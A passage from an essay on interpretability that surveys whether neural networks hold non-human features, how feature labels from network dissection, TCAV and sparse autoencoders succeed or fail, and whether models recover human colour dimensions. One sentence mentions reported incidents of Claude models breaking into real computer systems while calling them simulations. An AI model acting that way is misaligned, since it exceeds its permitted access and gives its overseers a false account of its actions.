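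But the file containing the whole fruit network might be a few megabytes, and it determines how the network treats every one of those vectors. Any distinction the network draws among them can therefore be described by that file plus a line or two specifying the distinction. So the network can't be using any of the sets that take 35 terabytes to describe.

A further problem is that a finite description need not be in human terms. The coordinates (2, 1, 0) are about as short as a description can be, but they don't make direction A any easier to understand. Even if every feature of a network had a short mathematical description, people might still not understand any of them.

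Pierucci and colleagues concede most of this. They say that most sets of states are arbitrary and that no model uses them. They accept that for finite networks the issue is how long a description must be, and they treat whether trained models have features outside human concepts as an empirical question. So the cardinality argument shows at most that mathematics doesn't rule out such features, and few people would have thought it did.

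### Finding what one looks for

Pierucci and colleagues' better argument starts from the features researchers have found, which represent sentiment, refusal, grammatical number, places, personality traits and many other familiar things. If networks can organize information in so many ways, why does nearly everything inside them look familiar? They compare this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we see no sign of anyone else in such a large universe.

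People who hold this view argue that researchers have mostly looked for familiar things. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect. Network Dissection compares the units of an image model with a fixed list of objects, parts, textures and colours. Researchers find a "persona vector" by starting from a plain English description of a character trait. Tools that translate activations into words can capture only what words can express.

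Suppose researchers test a layer for 50 human concepts and find 45 of them. They would get the same result whether the layer had no other features or ten thousand others. The result is good evidence that the network represents many human concepts, but it isn't evidence about what else the network contains.

Sparse autoencoders partly escape this criticism because they don't need a target, but they still rely on human assumptions. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. Researchers choose such assumptions partly because they expect the results to be easier to understand. If a feature is curved, or active on half of all inputs, the autoencoder might split it into pieces or miss it. Researchers then commonly judge the autoencoder by how many of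 its entries they can label, which also favours familiar features.

This weakens one reason for thinking that non-human features are rare, but gives no reason to think they are common. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap with human concepts in language models, which learn mostly from human writing and then from human instructions and preferences. They expect unfamiliar features to be more common in systems that learn from signals people have few words for, such as the output of chemical sensors. They expect the same in groups of AI agents trained to cooperate, since that training rewards signals other agents can use, whether or not people can read them.

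### Boge's functional concept proxies

Networks used in science often work on data that people understand poorly. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, begins with AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, said that AlphaFold had made it easier to predict a protein's structure but hadn't directly improved anyone's understanding of how the structure depends on the sequence.

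Boge thinks today's networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts, which would have to connect flexibly with other meaningful concepts. A proxy is something in the network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not all. For example, researchers found units in an image generator whose activity matched the presence of trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units in such generators produced greyish-violet smudges, which Boge takes as a sign that the network had learned how pixels go together and not what a bedroom is.

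His most detailed example comes from particle physics. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognize simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They gave it basic measurements but not the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from those measurements. Then they reweighted the data so that every value of the mass was equally common, which removed the information the mass would have provided. In one version of the simulation, the network's performance fell to the level of guessing. In another, it fell that far only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. The network had apparently been relying on both quantities, though neither was among its inputs.

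A network called SciNet did something similar with a pendulum. It had to predict the pendulum's position from earlier positions, passing all the information it needed through three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was hardly active.

These networks had found quantities that physicists already knew, but Boge worries about what happens when networks find quantities that physicists don't know. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that people thought could do arithmetic until they discovered he was watching his trainer for hints. Researchers often worry that a network, like Hans, gets good results from accidental clues that won't be there in new data. An actually smart Hans would rely on features that are robust across the data and very useful for prediction, but that people can't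 see or have no concept for. Scientists would then make successful predictions without the understanding that usually comes with them.

SciNet could easily have learned a feature that researchers couldn't interpret. They could tell what its units stood for because they knew which constants to plot them against. If the damping constant had been unknown to physics, they would have found a unit that clearly mattered without knowing what it measured.

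However, in all the physics examples, the feature turned out to match a human concept. They show that networks can find useful quantities by themselves, but it is an extrapolation to say that networks can also find quantities beyond human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues could correctly reply that the researchers had only tested for known quantities, but that leaves the question open. Boge calls the problem contingent, meaning that nothing forces networks to succeed in this way, and he thinks interpretability methods may help with it. He is also mainly worried about concepts that people don't have yet.

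### Artefacts and mixtures

The main objection to this view is that a feature without a name may not be a feature of the network. It may be an artifact of the tool that found it, or a mixture of familiar features that a better tool would separate.

Mixtures arise easily. Suppose a layer represents "green" as (1, 0) and "long" as (0, 1), and a cucumber has the vector (3, 1). An autoencoder with these two entries would write it as

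3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

An autoencoder with the entries (1, 1) and (1, −1) would write it as

2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1).

Both are exact, and both use two entries. But nobody would have a word for (1, −1), which stands for being green to the extent that one isn't long. The pressure to use few entries would favour the familiar pair if green things and long things often appeared separately, but the autoencoder might well learn the other pair if they usually appeared together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that no general theorem yet shows that the features researchers recover are the only correct ones, or all there are.

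In practice, autoencoders trained on the same layer don't all learn the same entries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different random starting point. They counted an entry as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had an entry within about 46 degrees of it. That is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most entries reappeared in nearly all of them or, less often, in almost none.

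The unstable entries mattered less to the model's predictions than the stable ones. Removing them did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four for every stable one to make up for their being active less often. They also weren't random, since different autoencoders placed them in roughly the same part of activation space but divided it up differently, as with the two ways of writing the cucumber.

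The stable entries were easier to explain, with 4.5 times as many perfect-scoring explanations as the unstable ones. Collecting entries without good labels is therefore an unreliable way to find xeno-representations, because many of those entries will be accidents of a particular training run. But this is a difference between groups, so there could still be stable, important entries that nobody can explain. GPT-2 is also a small, old model, and larger models might be different.

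Some autoencoder entries that look like accidents of training are caused by something in the model itself, though. An autoencoder is meant to keep most entries at zero, but some are active on 10% to 50% of the words and word fragments in a text. These frequent entries are hard to interpret, and researchers suspected that the training procedure had produced them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of these entries from the activations of Gemma 2 and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. The new autoencoder learned almost no frequent entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries, it still learned many frequent ones.

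Many of these features later turned out to be describable in human terms. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter. One pair tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word, which people had missed because they were looking at which words activated the pair.

One group of these entries responds to different topics in different texts. In one text, a pair of them separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one entry or the other and asked a language model to judge which of the two the result resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge called 2% to 5% of the results unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

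This comes close to what Pierucci and colleagues are looking for, since the entries have a real effect and no fixed topic describes them. But Sun and colleagues propose that the entries keep track of whichever topic is current, much as "here" refers to a different place for each speaker. They admit they can't rule out a general feature that nobody can interpret. Still, their description fits, and it suggests that people may fail to interpret a feature because they expect the wrong kind of answer.

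### What would count as a confirmed case

An experiment to separate the possibilities would start with a feature that has a clear effect and no good description. It could then go through these steps:

1. Train new autoencoders with other starting points and sizes, and try other methods as well. If the feature doesn't come back, it probably belongs to the tool.
2. Check that it has the same effect each time. Two entries can point in similar directions without being interchangeable, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of match separately.
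3. Try to predict the amount of the feature on new inputs from a large set of familiar features. Then remove the part they predict and see whether the rest still has the effect. If it doesn't, the feature was a mixture.
4. Compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, on data that played no part in finding the feature.
5. Try to teach the feature to people, with good examples and plenty of time.

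Step 3 is the most important one for answering the main objection. Suppose twenty familiar features account for 95% of the variation in the unnamed feature, and removing the remaining 5% changes nothing. Then people can understand the unnamed feature through those twenty. If the output depends mainly on the remaining 5%, the unnamed feature is a serious candidate for one that cannot be put in human terms.

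Nobody seems to have reported a feature that passes all five steps. Pierucci and colleagues say that their own examples, such as "syntactic braid" and "symmetroid", are hypothetical. They also discuss the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while describing them as simulations, but warn against taking these as evidence of a xeno-representation.

Even a feature that passed would only be one that nobody had interpreted so far. In 1900, a network that predicted atomic spectra might have relied on electron spin, and physicists could have put the feature through every one of these steps without finding out what it was, because they didn't introduce the concept of spin until the 1920s.

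## Whether a human name shows that a feature is understood

Physicists in 1900 would have had no name for a feature that tracked electron spin, so they would have known they were missing something. When a feature has a familiar name, people have no such sign that their understanding may be incomplete. If matching a human concept were enough for understanding, a unit labelled "aeroplane" would need no further study. Whether it needs more depends partly on how it was labelled.

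### Three ways to name a feature

Network dissection names the single units of an image network automatically. David Bau and others introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version to VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They marked the places in each photograph where a unit was most active, counting only the top 1% of its activations. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours appeared. The score for a unit and a concept is

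overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them),

taken over all the photographs. If the unit's region covers 10 squares of a grid, an aeroplane covers 20, and 6 squares belong to both, the overlap is 6/24, or 25%. Each unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap.

In a late layer with 512 units, Bau and colleagues found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, counting only overlaps of at least 4%. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an overlap of 9%, although the network had received only labels for scenes, such as airfields and hangars, and none for aeroplanes.

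In feature visualization, a program generates an image that makes a chosen unit more active, and a person looks at the image and says what it shows. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert describe the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The program starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels to increase the unit's activity. Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine patterns that never occur in photographs, so the program also penalizes such patterns or requires the image to keep activating the unit when shifted and rotated.

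An image generated to activate one unit in GoogLeNet, an image network, looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several varied images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had curves that went the other way. They concluded that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon.

The third method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts from the name. Been Kim and others introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It works like this:

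1. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures that don't.
2. A linear probe learns to separate the activation vectors of the two sets at some layer.
3. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary becomes the concept's vector.
4. The user shifts activations along that vector and checks whether the score for some class, such as "zebra", changes.

TCAV tests whether a human concept affects a network's output, as well as whether the concept matches something in the network. Its last step tests for the effect, which the other two methods do not do by themselves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affects a network's score for "doctor".

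### Why examples do not settle a name

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that all these methods are unreliable because they require people to specify or recognize a concept from a limited set of instances, which always fits more than one meaning. When people see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

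Räz considers this a version of a problem Quine raised about translation. In Quine's example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "rabbit parts that are still attached", and pointing at more rabbits won't show which.

The fruit network shows how TCAV can go wrong in this way. Suppose a user wants a vector for "yellow" and collects photographs of bananas and grapefruit, with limes as the counterexamples. A probe separates the two sets perfectly with a cut-off at 1.5 units of A, so direction A becomes the vector for "yellow". The test of its effect also succeeds, because adding one unit of A to a lime's vector changes the output to "banana". But green plantains have more A than any yellow fruit. The user would have found the error if they had thought to include plantains among the counterexamples.

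Räz adds that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument applies to network dissection, because the method uses a fixed list of concepts. The argument is that the best explanation in a limited set may still be false.

I think the aeroplane example is less troubling than Quine's, because researchers can show a network any picture they like. They could draw shiny tubes without wings and gliders without windows, and see which activate the unit. If no possible picture fit one of two names but not the other, the choice of name would hardly matter for predicting the network's behaviour.

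Bau and colleagues tested unit 150, labelled "aeroplane", on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs in which two of the 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. With a suitable threshold, the unit told aeroplanes from other things with 85.6% accuracy, giving both groups equal weight. Because aeroplanes are rare in ImageNet, even this accuracy produces many false alarms. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups and the classes are the same size, then among 100,000 photographs it picks out 171 of the 200 aeroplanes and about 14,400 other things. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more aeroplanes. The unit clearly has something to do with aeroplanes, but a person who took the label literally would often be wrong about when it is active.

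Räz recommends testing names by combining methods that can fail for different reasons, and by making artificial pictures whose parts and textures are also labelled. Agreement between feature visualisation and TCAV would be some evidence for a name, since the first optimizes an image and the second uses chosen examples. But a person still has to interpret the optimized image, and may see an aeroplane in it for the same reason that they chose photographs of aeroplanes.

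He also wants researchers to study whole layers, because concepts compete for limited room and how a network represents one may depend on the others. This competition might explain why some units respond to several different things, such as one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. He calls the set of concepts in a layer its "conceptual space", but unlike Gärdenfors's use of the term, his doesn't require quality dimensions or convex regions.

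### The coffee feature and the coffins

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because software writes most of the labels. Ronge and colleagues tested labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders that includes one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features. The researchers checked which words activated a feature, then amplified or suppressed it to see how the model's text changed.

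Some labels matched how their features behaved. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they amplified a feature for sadness and regret, the model continued cheerful openings as sorrowful stories.

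A feature in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. Suppressing the feature changed the word but not the object, so the feature seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. A feature labelled "Morocco" was similarly active on "morsel" and "morals".

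The software could easily have made this mistake. If 97 of every 100 words that begin with "coff" in ordinary text are about coffee, the description "references to coffee" predicts the feature correctly for those 97. It fails mainly in texts about funerals, which may not have been in the sample.

The labels also distinguished poorly between features. Layer 18 has five features whose descriptions mention coffee, including one about café culture and one about wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each description. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists. The wine-and-coffee feature was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Another feature, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all words and word fragments.

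The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to rely on labels for safety. That is reasonable, but the coffin case isn't evidence against human terms in general. "Words that begin with *coff*" is a human description that fits what the feature does. Ronge and colleagues treat the case as evidence against interpretable features because they were looking for concepts rather than strings of letters. A reader who only wants to predict the model should be satisfied with the corrected label.

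### Accurate names for features with no effect

A label can also describe a feature's activity correctly even though the feature has no effect on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial languages, so that they knew which properties a model had to track. One language was a simple fragment of English, and another was arithmetic with each operator written before the expressions it applies to. To write this arithmetic correctly, a model has to keep count of how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1, an operator that takes two expressions raises it by 1, and a digit lowers it by 1.

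The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. One entry had a correlation of 0.985 with adjectives. Another was active when exactly one expression was missing, with a correlation of 0.972. Most people would accept "adjective" and "one to go" as names for these entries.

Menon and colleagues held each entry at various values while the model wrote, from its largest absolute value down to the negative of that value. Changing the adjective entry had essentially no visible effect on the grammar or the mix of parts of speech. They tested the arithmetic entry on unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model supplied exactly the number needed each time, whatever the entry's value.

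The English model must have used information about adjectives, because only a noun can follow an adjective in its language and over 99% of its sentences were grammatical. Perhaps other directions also carried this information, so changing one entry made no difference. Whatever the reason, someone who knew the entry's name would have predicted an effect that didn't occur.

Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders to find entries that affect the model's output, with some success. They mixed the entries for two words in the same sequence, say 70% of one and 30% of the other, and penalized the autoencoder if the model's output differed from the two words' separate outputs mixed in the same proportions. Entries for adjectives, verbs and adverbs then changed the text in the expected ways, though the grammar soon broke down. They found nothing comparable in the arithmetic language.

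These models had only two layers, and results from larger ones are more mixed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, where the right label is hardly in doubt. They deleted such features at every layer of several models, using several families of autoencoder. Deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder family and layer. So features with accurate labels of this simple kind usually do affect the model's score for the word they are named after.

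But the size of the effect depended on the autoencoder. With Llama Scope, which Ronge and colleagues also used, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. For example, a word that was originally the model's fifth choice would count as recovered if it ended up no lower than tenth. Features with the same name can therefore matter a lot to the model's output in one dictionary and very little in another.

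### Why a label needs causal support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often describe their evidence as if it showed more than it does. They distinguish three kinds of claim, which require increasingly strong evidence. For a feature labelled "refusal", these would be:

- **Association:** the feature tends to be active when the model refuses a request.
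- **Intervention:** changing the feature changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on a particular prompt that the model answered, it would have refused if the feature had been stronger.

An automatic label is evidence only that a description is associated with a feature's activity. Joshi and colleagues add that even random structures can score highly on how well a description predicts their activity. In a pilot study, they judged that about half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That judgment depended on how people usually understand verbs such as "encodes", so some researchers may have meant less than their wording suggested.

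The argument explains why a label can work in one setting and fail in another. In texts about breakfast, the letters "coff" appear alongside mentions of the drink, so a feature associated with the letters is also associated with the drink. In funeral notices, the letters appear in "coffin" without any mention of the drink, so a label based on that association stops working.

Intervening on the feature doesn't automatically fix this. Suppressing the layer 29 feature in a text about breakfast would presumably remove the word "coffee", which would seem to confirm the wrong label. The funeral sentence was informative because the two possible names implied different results there. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that steering shows that a direction gives some control over behaviour, but that the direction may combine several concepts or rely on a shortcut the model doesn't normally use.

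### Activation and functional role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a standard that covers both halves of the problem. Part of a network represents a concept if

1. it is active when the input contains instances of the concept, and
2. removing or changing it takes away or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions.

By this standard, a part represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do common sums without it. Ronge and colleagues based their standard on this one. The first condition should presumably also require the part to be mostly inactive the rest of the time, or the climate change feature would satisfy it for nearly every concept.

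Freiesleben applies the standard to the units that the original network dissection study labelled "airplane", of which one network had as many as 37. He finds the activation evidence weak because a unit needed an overlap of only 4% to get a label, and even the best examples in the study reached only about 30%. On the units' role, he cites a follow-up study in which removing units lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm, and concludes that they don't represent aeroplanes.

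The complaint about low overlap is partly unfair. In the 2020 version, each unit's region covers 1% of the total area by definition. If a concept covers 5%, the overlap score can't exceed 20%, even if the unit's whole region lies inside the concept. But if aeroplanes also cover about 1%, a difference in size can't explain unit 150's low score of 9%. Only about a sixth of each region would then lie inside the other.

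The inference about removing all 37 units is more doubtful. Suppose a network needs at least 10 active aeroplane units to recognize an airfield. Removing any one of the 37 would change nothing, while removing all of them would be disastrous. The 2020 study tested groups of units, and the results for ski resorts suggest that groups can matter much more than single units:

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
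|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 left the network almost unable to recognize ski resorts but hardly affected its overall performance. This is good evidence that the units have a specific role and that their labels provide some information about it.

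The ski resort experiment still falls short of Freiesleben's second condition, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance for ski resorts, not by their names, and measured accuracy on ski resorts. To show that a group of units represents snow, they would need to remove the units labelled "snow" and find that the network did worse on snowy scenes of all kinds but no worse on beaches. The equivalent test for aeroplanes would remove all 37 units together. Freiesleben's conclusion is safest as a claim about single units, and he allows that a network might learn human concepts and spread each one over many units.

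By the same standard, the layer 29 feature in Llama fails when it is named "coffee" but does fairly well when it is named "words that begin with *coff*". Whether a feature meets the standard therefore depends on the name it is given.

### What this means for the four views

A label is useful because it helps researchers decide what to test. Without the label "aeroplane", researchers would have had no reason to test unit 150 on photographs of airliners. The label on the layer 18 coffee feature correctly predicted when the feature would be active and what amplifying it would do. For someone choosing among 32,000 features, even a label that is wrong a third of the time saves a lot of work.

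Giving a feature a familiar name doesn't show that the network uses human dimensions. A unit could pick out most aeroplanes by comparing surfaces, without using anything like the dimensions of shape that people use. Lists of familiar labels are therefore weaker support than they appear for the view that a network needs human dimensions to be interpretable.

If being a convex region is enough to make a feature interpretable, its name matters less, because the region has the same shape whether people call it "coffee" or "coff". For the same reason, convexity can't help anyone choose between the two names, even though they lead to different predictions about whether the feature will respond to a funeral notice that mentions a coffin.

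If people can learn machine concepts, they should test their understanding of features with familiar names as strictly as they test it for features with unfamiliar ones. Suppose a feature labeled "references to coffee" also responds to coffins. Someone who had read only the label would fail a quiz that included coffins, while someone who had studied mixed examples without the label might pass within minutes. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' idea of using new words to guard against confirmation bias, at least until someone has tested the familiar word.

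A feature with a human name may still track something people have no concept for. If it coincided with aeroplanes in every photograph tested so far, it might be labelled "aeroplane", and researchers who looked for such features only among the unlabelled ones would miss it. But a failed label doesn't show that a feature can't be put in human terms, because the right description may be an ordinary one that nobody had tried, as with "coff" and the texture of fur.

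## Whether networks recover human dimensions such as colour and shape

A label like "aeroplane" gives little information about the dimensions a network uses to recognise aeroplanes. To find these dimensions, researchers compare how similar things are in the network's representations with how similar people judge them to be. They have done this most often for colour, because psychologists had already measured how alike different colours look.

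### What recovery could mean

Suppose people see four tiles, coloured dark grey, light grey, dark red and light red, and judge the difference in lightness to be as large as the difference in redness.

A network could recover the distances between colours without recovering the dimensions people use to describe them. Suppose it stores lightness plus redness as one number and lightness minus redness as another. Every distance between two coloured tiles is then larger, by the same factor, than if the network stored lightness and redness separately. Its distances would still perfectly match people's judgements of which tiles are alike, even though neither number is lightness. Real networks match these judgements only partly, and a moderate score for distances doesn't show which dimensions produced it.

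A probe that can read lightness is better evidence that the network represents it. In this network, a probe can do so by adding the two numbers and halving the result. But a readable dimension doesn't guarantee similar distances. Suppose another network stores redness unchanged and multiplies lightness by ten. A probe can still read redness perfectly, although light grey is now ten times as far from dark grey as dark red is.

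In the most demanding sense, a network recovers lightness only if it has a separate axis for lightness and uses it. Increasing the value along that axis should change the output as a lighter tile would, without affecting anything that depends on redness. Only an intervention can show this, and most studies of human dimensions don't include one.

### Colour words in language models

The usual standard for human colour perception is CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly corresponds to how different they look.

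Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared CIELAB with three early language models trained only on text. They took the 18 most common colour words from a survey in which 51 Americans named 330 colour chips, and checked whether words for similar colours had similar vectors. For one of the models, BERT, the rank correlation reached 0.24 when all the words appeared in the same simple sentences, so BERT's vectors matched CIELAB about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours was more alike, compared with 50% by chance.

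A probe scored much higher than the comparison of distances, but its result is less trustworthy because the score may have come largely from how the chips' vectors were made. When the probe predicted the chips' positions in CIELAB from BERT's vectors, it explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did after the researchers had shuffled the chips' colours. Each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. If 34 people called a chip "red" and 17 called it "orange", its vector was two thirds "red" and one third "orange". That mixture contains information about the shade whatever the two words' vectors are. Eighteen random vectors might have done nearly as well, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points.

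Newer models don't match CIELAB closely either. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their similarity to CIELAB on colour descriptions mostly stayed below 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was highest in the first few layers and had fallen about 80% by the last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than ones without, such as "dull teal".

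In samples of 122 descriptions, three of the models matched CIELAB best at layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any processing. These vectors apparently contain some colour structure, which the models lose in later layers as they predict the next word.

A probe at Mistral's sixth layer still separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. As with the tiles, a distinction can be readable even when the distances are wrong. The test is also easy, because a probe could pass it by learning which words go with warm colours.

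The models' arrangements of colours were more consistent across languages than with human vision. Depending on the model, the average similarity between the arrangements for two languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a geometry of colour language rather than colour perception.

Comparing distances is a stricter test when the colours are unlabelled. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used an algorithm that matches the colours in two sets of distances from the pattern of distances alone. They found correspondences between people's colour similarities and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is compatible with the weak match inside other models, since a model's answers may depend on directions that contribute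 little to the overall distances between its activations.

In the most demanding sense, a model recovers colour only if it uses its arrangement of colours, and testing this requires changing the model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B about 900 colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use, and found that the activations at layer 19 form a curved bowl. The paper tests for use by moving an activation in small steps from one hue to the next and recording how the model completes a sentence. However, a hex code encodes the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so some of the bowl's shape may come from the code rather than from what the model knows about how colours look.

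### Colour in vision models

Vision models receive colours as input, but researchers disagree about which models arrange colours as people do. According to the review in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgments for 93 colours. Only CLIP models, which learn to pair pictures with captions, matched those judgments in fine detail.

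*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared 11 networks with a survey of 2,496 people, using 330 colour chips rendered as shaded spheres. The survey gives each colour a degree of membership in 86 categories, so a colour can be mostly red and partly orange. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched the survey best, with correlations of 0.67. No other network scored above 0.58, and CLIP did no better than most. After the researchers removed what ordinary colour distance could explain, the autoencoders' lead was larger, 0.47 to 0.28.

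They suggest that a network that has to redraw pixels must keep their colours, but note that the networks also differed in training data and size. In networks trained with captions, probes read the colour of the main object in natural photographs 12 to 14 points more accurately than the colour of the background. In masked autoencoders, the gap was at most 2 points. This may be because a caption is more likely to mention a red car than a grey road.

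Which network looks most human therefore depends on which human data researchers choose. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest colour differences people can see. For each of 18 reference colours, the researchers sampled 250 colours that people can't distinguish from the reference and 250 that people can. From these 500, they selected the 250 that the network placed closest to the reference. The score was the number of colours in both the network's group and the group people can't distinguish from the reference, divided by the number in at least one of the two groups.

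The best of 50 networks scored about 0.22, which Ehab and colleagues interpret as weak agreement. But a random choice of 250 colours would include about 125 from the human group, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. To score below that, a network would have to place the colours people can distinguish closer to the reference than the ones they can't. It's unlikely that all 50 networks do this, so the published method may leave out a step. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the score is not good evidence for or against agreement.

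The best evidence for separate colour axes comes from image generators. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture into four channels before working on it. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias et al., 2025) reports that colour in these channels runs along three axes: black to white, magenta to green, and blue to orange. One channel carries only colour. Another mixes colour with shape, and the channel with most of the brightness information also carries most of the shape. The axes are close to the opponent axes of human vision, but the channels don't separate colour from shape as people do.

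The same review describes work by Pach and others on FLUX, another image generator. They found that part of its compressed space is organized roughly by hue, saturation and lightness, the dimensions of human colour space. They used this part to change the colour of generated objects, which shows that the generator uses these dimensions. This finding is less surprising than it would be in a classifier, because a program that compresses pictures has to preserve colours to redraw them. The researchers found the axes with uniformly coloured images, which can't show how the network stores a colour alongside everything else in a real photograph.

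### Sound, touch and the look of rocks

Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the comparison to other senses in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They had GPT models rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, such as colours or tones, and the ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. But people have written a great deal about colours and octaves, and a model could produce these ratings from that text alone.

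Text seems to carry less about the senses when the task covers ordinary words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words. The models came close to people's ratings on features such as how emotional a word is, but not on those tied to the senses or movement. The 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, including on touch, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on pictures.

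In contrast, Marjieh and colleagues found that training on pictures did not necessarily help GPT-4 with visual comparisons. The tasks may explain the difference. A model needs only a few facts about colour words to rate scarlet as closer to orange than to blue, but few texts state how strongly people associate "velvet" with touch. Neither result shows whether the models have an internal axis for any of these qualities.

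Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked for single dimensions. They showed models every pair of 360 photographs of rocks, 64,620 pairs in all, and asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space so that the distances fit the ratings, to give each rock a position in eight dimensions. Finally, they rotated and stretched each model's space to fit the human one. These are the correlations between matching dimensions for two of the models:

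| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 |
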